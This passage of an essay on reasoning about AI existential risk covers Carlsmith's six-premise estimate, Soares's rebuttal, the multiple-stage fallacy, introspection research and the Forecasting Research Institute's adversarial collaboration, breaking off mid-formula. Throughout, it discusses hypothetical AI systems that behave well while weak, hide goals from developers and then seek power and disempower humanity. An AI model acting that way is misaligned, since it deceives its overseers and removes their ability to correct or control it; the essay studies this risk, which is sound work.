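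Writing an argument out this way takes time and makes for dry reading, and Van Nostrand warns that demanding it too early can stop a new idea from developing. She also tends to walk away from vague arguments because answering them is exhausting, so clear authors get more objections than vague ones.

### The two intuitions as premises

Written out, the alarmed intuition looks something like this:

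1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals and are able to overcome human resistance.
2. While these systems are still weak, they will behave well.
3. Some of them will nevertheless have goals that humans get in the way of.
4. Developers will not discover this and fix it in time.
5. Once these systems can overcome human resistance, they will act on their goals, and humans will permanently lose control.

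The argument doesn't need the good behaviour in premise 2, though that is the part people find sinister. A system that behaved badly from the start could also take control if nobody managed to fix it. Good behaviour only makes premise 4 more believable, since it gives developers less reason to look for a fault. Many sceptics will grant premise 1 for the sake of argument, and anyone who accepts the first four premises will find premise 5 hard to reject, though they might question "permanently". The argument depends most on premise 3, because if no powerful system has goals that humans get in the way of, good behaviour can't be hiding such goals.

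Premise 3 covers both pretence and training that fails to carry over. By Van Nostrand's standards, the person should also say why they believe the premise, and many people would have to answer "gut feeling".

Sceptics can use the same format. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out the case for alarm in steps so that she could list the gaps in it. Her outline begins with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Her reasons include that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. A reader can accept the economic reason and still doubt the one about training.

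The sceptical intuition, that societies will absorb AI, also needs writing out:

1. AI affects the world mainly through the organisations that adopt it.
2. Organisations adopt new technology slowly.
3. Slow adoption gives people time to notice harms and correct them.
4. Therefore AI will not cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Most of the evidence that sceptics cite, such as hospitals hiring more radiologists, supports premise 2. But the conclusion depends heavily on premise 1, and on the word "mainly", because a catastrophe could happen through a single route that bypasses organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan address attackers in a separate argument, but to reach the conclusion, a sceptic also needs an argument about AI systems that act on their own.

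### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the alarmed case far more carefully. His premises are about what he calls APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would do for them. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and they all concern the period up to 2070:

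1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
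6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

By existential catastrophe he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so it doesn't have to involve extinction. Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises.

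Carlsmith explains where his numbers come from, but he supports some with much more argument than others. The 65% is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. The 80% allows for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do most of the work instead. He gives premise 3 only 40% because developers need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one, and he expects testing to catch many systems that don't. He thinks smaller accidents would probably have warned people before the damage reached a trillion dollars, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%.

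He also gives reasons to distrust his own judgment. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He says he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that any of the premises was false.

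Other people can examine his premises one at a time, which would be hard to do with a claim like "AI will turn on us". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the premises as a series of related claims and looks at the evidence for some of them. One of the claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

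### How far the result moves

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave his own quick figures for the six premises. The table shows his figures next to Carlsmith's, along with what Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes if one premise changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Total if this is 10 points lower | Total if this is 10 points higher | Soares |
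|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | | | 69% |

No single change of this size changes the total much, but someone who is a bit more worried than Carlsmith about one premise may well be a bit more worried about the rest. If the probabilities of the first five premises all rise by ten percentage points, the total is 12%, and if they all fall by ten, it is 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess also varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

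His May 2022 note, which raised his total to more than 10%, gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which of them changed. Doubling his figure for premise 3 would be enough, but so would modest increases in most of the others.

The difference between Carlsmith and Soares is much easier to trace. Soares's total is more than 13 times Carlsmith's, and most of that comes from premises 3 and 5. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for just those two, his total would rise from 5% to about 27%.

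They then argued about why they differ on premise 5. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people will probably get no warning on that scale. He also expects them to waste any warning they do get. He says Covid was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he was betting that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, there would be research bans, and countries might threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change things, but thinks an AI is unlikely to be powerful enough to cause it yet too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith had been considering raising his 40%, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage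 may be closer to losing control than he had assumed.

Some of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith may be about definitions. Soares said he was using his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about, without trying to match Carlsmith's, so they may have been estimating the probabilities of slightly different claims.

### The multiple-stage objection

Soares also objects to the whole method of breaking a prediction into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky named the mistake Soares has in mind the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's best-known example, as *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts, is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%.

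There is nothing wrong with multiplying. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The difficulty is in estimating the chance of passing each stage given that Trump has passed the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of getting through each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the race starts, his chance of getting through any particular stage is 50%. But if he gets through the first few, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance at the next is close to 90%. His chance of getting through all six is ½ × 0.9⁶ plus a negligible amount for the weak candidate, which is about 27%. Someone who used 50% for every stage would get about 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of about 17.

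Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's complaint at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them) works "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is less persuasive than watching him do it. He also says that people forget there may be other routes to the same result, and that they like moderate probabilities, so anyone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

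Kaufman replied that he had made all his figures conditional, and that he had looked for other routes and found only extremely unlikely ones. He hadn't been looking for a low answer either, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages properly, but thought the method was still better than guessing the total. Businesses use it to predict sales, by estimating how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. That is a fair defence of the method in general, but a business can count how many customers got through each step last month, and nobody can do that for APS systems.

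The objection to Carlsmith's estimate is that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and suspected that it came mostly from the method. Carlsmith had anticipated this, and in an appendix he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he already had the six-premise answer in mind and was trying to be consistent.

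Soares's own figures are a slightly better test, because he chose them quickly and didn't try to make them match. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so adding premises lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by about a tenth. He was guarding against the effect, so it may be larger for other people, but it would have to be far larger to explain most of a thirteenfold gap. The two also give different reasons for their numbers, which suggests that they really disagree about AI.

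Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for optimism, with a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. That didn't reassure Soares, because in this version humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. He wanted an argument in which survival requires several things at once. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, which is Yudkowsky's objection about forgotten routes applied to a pessimist's argument.

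Carlsmith's more general answer was that some predictions do require many things to go a certain way. If someone says that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of those events. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If an underlying fact connects the stages, he would make it a premise. In Silver's case, the premise could be that Trump is a very effective campaigner, which the strong and weak candidates above were meant to represent. For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the premise might be that Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

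Looking for extra routes to disaster can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%. If each really has a 2% chance, the total is 18%, and few readers have an intuitive sense of the difference between 10% and 2%.

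### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

The dispute came up again when a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, which he thinks is a horrifying number. He listed five ways the disaster might not happen. There is a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that roughly today's training methods keep them from becoming dangerous, and if those fail, a 70% chance that better methods work. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that an AI does something frightening enough for people to shut it down in time. Finally, there is a 20% chance that AI isn't capable of killing or disempowering everyone. The chance that all five fail is

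0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and had said that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards failed. Harms thinks saying so isn't enough. He objects above all to a remark about taking "the outside view on each step", which he reads as applying general uncertainty to every stage separately. He imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a century one year at a time, starting with 2026. If this person cautiously gave each year a 95% chance of survival, they would conclude that humanity has a 0.6% chance of lasting the century.

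This criticism looks strongest when applied to the two figures for alignment. Bentham's Bulldog gives today's methods a 70% chance of working, and gives better methods the same 70% if today's fail. But that failure would suggest the problem is harder than he thought, and should probably make him less hopeful about the better methods. He has separate reasons for hope at that stage, such as getting help from AI systems and reading models' internal workings. Still, if he lowered the second figure to 40%, his total would double to 5.2%.

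Harms also used the method on one of the hopeful stages, in which people shut down a dangerous AI in time. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join forces, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these five things has an 80% chance, all five together have a 33% chance, well below the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog allowed. A reader objected that the argument for doom needs many things to be true, so the argument against it needs only one of them to be false. That is correct for the argument as a whole, but it doesn't answer Harms, because one particular way of escaping doom can still need five things to go right.

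A commenter also found a mistake in Harms's essay. Harms had attacked the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would be enough to align AI, but Bentham's Bulldog had used the term loosely for current methods in general. Harms agreed that his criticism was too narrow and promised to edit it. Bentham's Bulldog also raised his own estimate of the chance that AI could kill everyone from 70% to 80%, after learning that the files that make up an AI model could probably run on a home computer. With his other figures unchanged, that increases the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

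### Guesses in a valid argument

These corrections were possible because each addressed a particular number or sentence. But nobody in these exchanges had measured the chance that alignment fails. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's methods have almost no chance of working, and they don't expect better ones to arrive in time. If Bentham's Bulldog agreed with them on those two stages and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 2.6% to 29%, and his arithmetic would be just as valid.

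Numbers can also make a guess look better supported than it is. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that give exact, rigorously cited counts of the neurons in the brain and then make vague promises about wellness. Carlsmith avoids this by calling his figures unstable and subjective and telling readers to hold them very lightly. He published them because he thought the phrase "significant risk" would be even less useful to people who wanted to disagree with him. He also thought his premises weren't worded precisely enough to be forecast properly, and he encouraged others to try writing more precise versions.

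## What putting a judgement into words can distort

Anyone who doubts Carlsmith's probability for a premise can substitute another and see how the overall probability changes. This tests his written argument, but it tests his worry only if he is worried for the reasons he wrote down, and people are bad at identifying their own reasons. They may invent reasons afterwards, give only the real reasons that are easy to put into words and lose sight of the rest, or drop a sound judgement because they can't defend it. Psychology experiments bear on each of these failures, though most of them used jam, posters and faces rather than forecasts.

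### Reasons for choices people never made

Social psychologists routinely ask people why they preferred a political candidate, bought a detergent or got divorced. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people answer with reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible but may not be the real ones.

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall later tested this in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

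In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson (2006) compared the invented reasons with the real ones by counting words and by using a statistical method that measures how similar texts are in meaning. He found very few differences. The same research group found choice blindness again with food and drink in *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010). Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when the two jams or teas were very different.

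These results show that a sincere and fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice. They don't show that people who received the face they had chosen also made up their reasons. Someone can really like a smile, and then talk about smiles again when handed the wrong photograph.

Someone who has worried about AI for ten years would be much harder to trick into defending the opposite view. The more likely problem is that they started worrying because their friends did, as Nielsen suspected of many people, and now sincerely explain the worry by describing the treacherous turn. A sceptic who finds prophets of doom tiresome may just as sincerely explain their doubts by talking about radiologists. Van Nostrand's test can sometimes detect this. If someone's stated reason is refuted and they still hold the belief, they probably held it for some other reason. This doesn't weaken the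 argument about the treacherous turn, since its merits don't depend on why anyone repeats it.

### The parts that are easy to say

Even people who report honestly on their reasons may leave most of them out. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. Each student tasted five jams. Half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives the results. The correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who hadn't explained themselves and 0.11 for those who had. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.)

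Wilson and Schooler think that students who had to give reasons focused on whatever they could name, such as how chunky a jam was, and then rated the jams by that. In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute seems to have worsened judgements in a different way, by making them more moderate, so that students distinguished less between good courses and bad ones. Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe premise by premise could make the same mistake if they give each premise a middling probability because nothing about it stands out.

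A later experiment tested whether people regret such choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 women looked at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down what they liked and disliked about each poster. Each woman then chose a poster in private to take home. Of the women who hadn't given reasons, 20 out of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 out of 22 of those who had. When an experimenter phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less happy with their posters than the women who hadn't.

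The women's written reasons suggest what went wrong. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, even though women who only looked at the posters didn't much like the humorous ones. Apparently it is easier to say what is good about a poster of a cat on a rope than about a Monet. The women's ratings then closely matched the reasons they had written (the average correlation was 0.93).

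The effect seemed to be concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. Giving reasons lowered their average rating of the paintings from 7.4 to 5.6 out of 9, while the ratings of women with more courses hardly changed. The study was small and the statistical evidence for this difference was weak, but the result matches an earlier study by the same laboratory on political attitudes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people are less affected because their beliefs about a subject mostly support the same judgement, so whichever reasons come to mind will fit what they already thought. Experts on AI risk may be less affected for the same reason, but people's beliefs can also become this consistent through years spent among those who agree with them, and writing out their reasons will then change their judgements just as little.

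There are reasons to doubt how much the jam study proves. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so their memories of them may have been muddled. Five others gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are far too few to settle the question. The MIT Press Reader also points out that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check.

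The study also does not show that people do better by not thinking. That claim comes from separate research. In one early experiment, 60% of people who had been distracted with anagrams picked the best of four imaginary cars, against 25% of those who had thought hard about the choice. Many researchers failed to repeat the result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had been distracted or had deliberated.

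A more basic limit on applying these findings to forecasts is that a forecast also has to match the world. If a woman likes the Monet until she starts explaining why, and likes it again a month later, there is a good case for calling the Monet her real preference. But someone's first estimate of AI risk may be just as wrong as the one they reach after writing, and there is no equivalent of the trained tasters to judge which is closer. The bias towards things that are easy to name probably does carry over. A sceptic can quote adoption figures more easily than they can convey a feel for how institutions muddle through, and an alarmed engineer can describe a thought experiment more easily than a sense, built up over years of debugging, of how complicated systems go wrong.

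### The bank robber

Describing something in words can also interfere with the memory of it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then described the robber in writing were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did not. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. The finding became standard in psychology textbooks, but the effect looked smaller in later studies.

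*Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up, and every laboratory registered its plan before collecting data. By mistake, people in the first round wrote their description straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The organisers then ran the tasks in the order used in the first of the original studies, with the crossword before the description and the line-up straight after it. This time, describing the robber lowered accuracy by 16 points across 22 laboratories, and all 22 found an effect in the same direction.

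The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. The two rounds can't show which delay matters, because changing the order altered both the wait before the description and the wait after it.

It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory of him or just made them more cautious. Among people who answered wrongly, those who had described him were less likely to accuse an innocent man and more likely to say that the robber wasn't there. That answer was always counted as a mistake because the robber was in every line-up. If some line-ups had left him out, it would sometimes have been correct.

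Of these experiments, this one has the strongest support but is probably the least relevant to AI risk. A witness can lose an accurate memory of a robber, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so there is no such memory to lose. A similar caution might still affect judgements about AI. After spending an hour writing about all the ways they could be wrong, a person may give a more cautious estimate without having learned anything about AI.

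### Failing to explain a zip

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied a case in which explaining seems to help people. They asked students how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of these worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil found this drop in several groups of students and called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Confidence dropped much less when people had to name capital cities or retell the plot of a film, which suggests that the students weren't overconfident about everything. They had mistaken knowing what a toilet does, and having seen some of its parts, for knowing how it works.

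Many views about AI probably contain the same illusion of understanding. Someone may feel they understand how an AI would take over until they have to say what it does on the first day, who tries to stop it, and why those people fail. A sceptic who says society will adapt may find it just as hard to say who will adapt and what will make them do so before the harm is done. A drop in confidence after trying to explain such a view is usually an improvement.

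Failing to explain a judgement can, however, make people doubt it too much. A person who can't explain how a zip works should think less of their grasp of mechanics, but they have no reason to doubt that their coat will close, because they have closed it hundreds of times. Similarly, a manager with long experience of hospitals might feel sure that a new system will take years to spread, then lose an argument about it to a colleague who has never worked in one but argues better. If the manager gives up the prediction, the argument has made them worse at predicting. But nobody has had the experience that could train their intuitions about superhuman AI in this way, so someone who loses confidence in such an intuition while trying to explain it has little other reason to trust it.

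### Problems that are hard to explain

Whole organisations can also favour what is easy to say. Wei Dai, whom Forethought, in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, describes as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety, made this argument in November 2025. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are then unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well release the system anyway. (This is slightly different from Van Nostrand's sense of the word. An author could set a problem out perfectly well and still go over a minister's head.)

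Dai argues that if leaders are holding back a system only because of the problems they can see, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the ones they can't see. Work on legible problems could therefore be worthless or even harmful, while making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists some that he has worked on, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research.

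He also describes how the idea came to him. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt "inexplicably bad" when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that. One morning he woke up with the argument in his head and concluded that he had really wanted people to work on the illegible problems. He may be right about himself, but given the experiments with the photographs, it shouldn't count for much that the explanation fits the feeling and came with a sense of discovery. He might have disliked the news for another reason, such as distrust of the company.

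Because Dai had put his feeling into words, readers could test the argument without settling that question, and they soon found its weakest premise. Several doubted that leaders would hold a system back even for a problem they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai himself added an objection, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem in today's models may teach researchers what they need to solve an illegible one later.

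The argument doesn't show that whatever is hard to explain is important. Some worries are hard to explain because they are confused, and several readers reasonably asked for examples. But Dai's worry about attention doesn't depend on his more doubtful claim that legible work does harm. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* mentions a small case in which reviewers liked a paper by Ngo and two colleagues on how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". That may have been a fair decision for a scientific venue, but if every venue decides the same way, people who rely on published papers will see only the risks that researchers can already measure.

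### Keeping both numbers

The simplest precaution is to write down a gut estimate before writing the argument. The person first fixes the exact claim and the date it refers to, then records a probability without defending it. Some evidence supports this order. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which attending to a feeling without explaining it didn't disrupt people's attitudes. Turning a feeling into a percentage goes a bit beyond attending to it, but falls well short of giving reasons.

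Next the person writes out the premises, multiplies their probabilities as Carlsmith did, and records the result beside the first number. They should try not to make the two match, which weakened his three-premise check. They should also make another intuitive estimate a few weeks later, when the reasons are no longer fresh. If that estimate has returned to the first number, the argument never really persuaded them. The argument may have left something out, or the person may be stubborn.

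Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone intuitively puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but gives the three premises of their argument probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to 3%. To reach 20% by changing only the last premise, they would have to raise it to 67%. If they can't believe 67%, they should look for a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out. They should also check that both numbers are about the same outcome, because someone asked about extinction may intuitively answer a question about whether AI will make life worse. If they find neither a missing route nor a mismatch, the 20% may only reflect dread.

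A sceptic may have the opposite gap, with a gut estimate of 1% and premises whose probabilities multiply to 12%. They may have accepted a premise only because they couldn't think of a reply on the spot, or, like Carlsmith, they may be unable to picture what they have agreed to. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* recommends using a detailed story to aid intuition, and tells one in which no single AI seizes power. Firms hand more and more decisions to slightly misaligned systems, until humans own a dwindling share of an economy they can no longer steer. The essay also tells a calmer story, in which AI systems run businesses much as a decent manager would. A sceptic who tries this should read both, because a vivid story can raise an estimate without adding any evidence, even though each detail that makes it easier to picture also makes it less likely to happen exactly as told.

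Averaging the gut estimate and the written estimate isn't like getting a second opinion, because both come from the same person and probably share many of the same mistakes. The average also hides the disagreement between them, which is the most useful thing in the record. On a question where long practice could have trained the person's intuition, the gut estimate may deserve most of the weight. It deserves less on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because other people can correct the written estimate but can do very little with a feeling. If the person has looked hard for the cause of the gap and found nothing, they can act mainly on the written estimate and keep the gut estimate beside it with its date, in case somebody later points out a premise they missed.

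## Finding the claims on which a disagreement turns

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69% came from two of the six premises. This was easy to see because both men had assigned probabilities to the same list. People who argue about AI rarely have such a list. They exchange their favourite points, and one of them can win several exchanges without affecting the other's conclusion, because it never depended on those points. Looking for cruxes helps people avoid wasting time this way.

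Let U be the larger claim, for example that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be some smaller claim. C is a crux for a person if the answer to C would change their credence in U:

P(U given C) ≠ P(U given not C)

By this definition almost anything is a crux to some tiny degree, so the size of the difference and the likelihood of each answer both matter. If AI killed a million people next year, nearly every sceptic would change their mind, but few sceptics expect to learn anything by waiting to see whether it does, because they think it very unlikely.

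### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit known for its workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that would change both their minds. They look for one roughly like this:

1. They state their disagreement concretely enough that both would recognise evidence about it.
2. Each of them separately lists the claims that would change their own mind.
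3. They compare lists and look for a claim that matters to both and that they disagree about.
4. Each imagines finding out that they were wrong about this claim, and checks whether they really would change their mind.
5. They find out whether the claim is true. If they can't, they treat it as a new disagreement and start again.

Suppose Mira thinks AI companies will eventually release a powerful system with a dangerous hidden goal, and Tom thinks they won't. Mira's list includes the claims that training often produces goals nobody intended and that developers can't detect them. Tom gives the first claim little weight because he assumes developers will catch whatever goes wrong. But he admits he would be worried too if they couldn't detect hidden goals. Mira and Tom could test the second claim by having one team secretly train a goal into a model while another team tries to find it.

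Before looking for results, Mira imagines reading that the second team succeeded nine times out of ten. She realizes she would be just as worried, because she expects a cleverer system to hide its goals better. Her crux is whether detection will keep working as systems become more capable, and Tom says this would matter to him too. They can't use the experiment to settle their disagreement, but they have avoided a long argument about a result that would not have changed her mind.

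Mira could be wrong about how she would react, since people are bad at knowing what their beliefs depend on. Knowing what kind of claim a crux is also helps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on a podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people can settle definitional cruxes by agreeing on what a word means, and some factual ones by looking up the answer. Mira and Tom's new crux is causal and concerns systems that nobody has built, so they may have to repeat the process a few more times.

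### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar on a larger scale, with numbers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would move each side. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) had failed to persuade one another.

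The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the concerned group to put it above 10%. That group were mostly AI safety researchers and researchers with broad knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups is no evidence of how far apart experts are in general.

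At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions may have contributed little to this slight convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so it is unclear whether they became more worried.

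Scientists who try this in their own fields also tend not to change each other's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". At least some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the 22 people in the AI project only read, made forecasts and talked.

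### Whether they had listened to each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, as some critics of the 2022 tournament suspected. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics were asked to read a long series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

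At the end, everyone wrote down the three best arguments on each side. The summaries mostly matched the other side's own account of its views. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought that it would be very hard to kill everyone and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups were not simply misunderstanding each other.

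The sceptics left out one notable argument when they listed the concerned group's arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the list didn't include the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. People can also summarise an argument well without feeling its force, as Carlsmith did for years. But the sceptics had spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, so a lack of effort on their part probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

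### How much an answer would teach someone

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have agreed much more once they assumed that a particular event had happened. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and allowed about an hour each for four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

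To rank these questions, the study used a measure called *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect the answer to C to teach them about U. In one of the study's examples, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. On average they should end up where they started:

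0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Carlsmith applied this coherence rule to his own estimate. It also let the organisers calculate the last figure from the other three, so they didn't have to ask for it.

The study doesn't measure value of information in percentage points, because its designers thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They used logarithms instead. A person's uncertainty about a claim to which they give probability p is

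H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

This is zero when they are certain either way and highest at 50%. The value of information is their uncertainty now minus their average uncertainty after they learn the answer. With logarithms to base 10, the example gives

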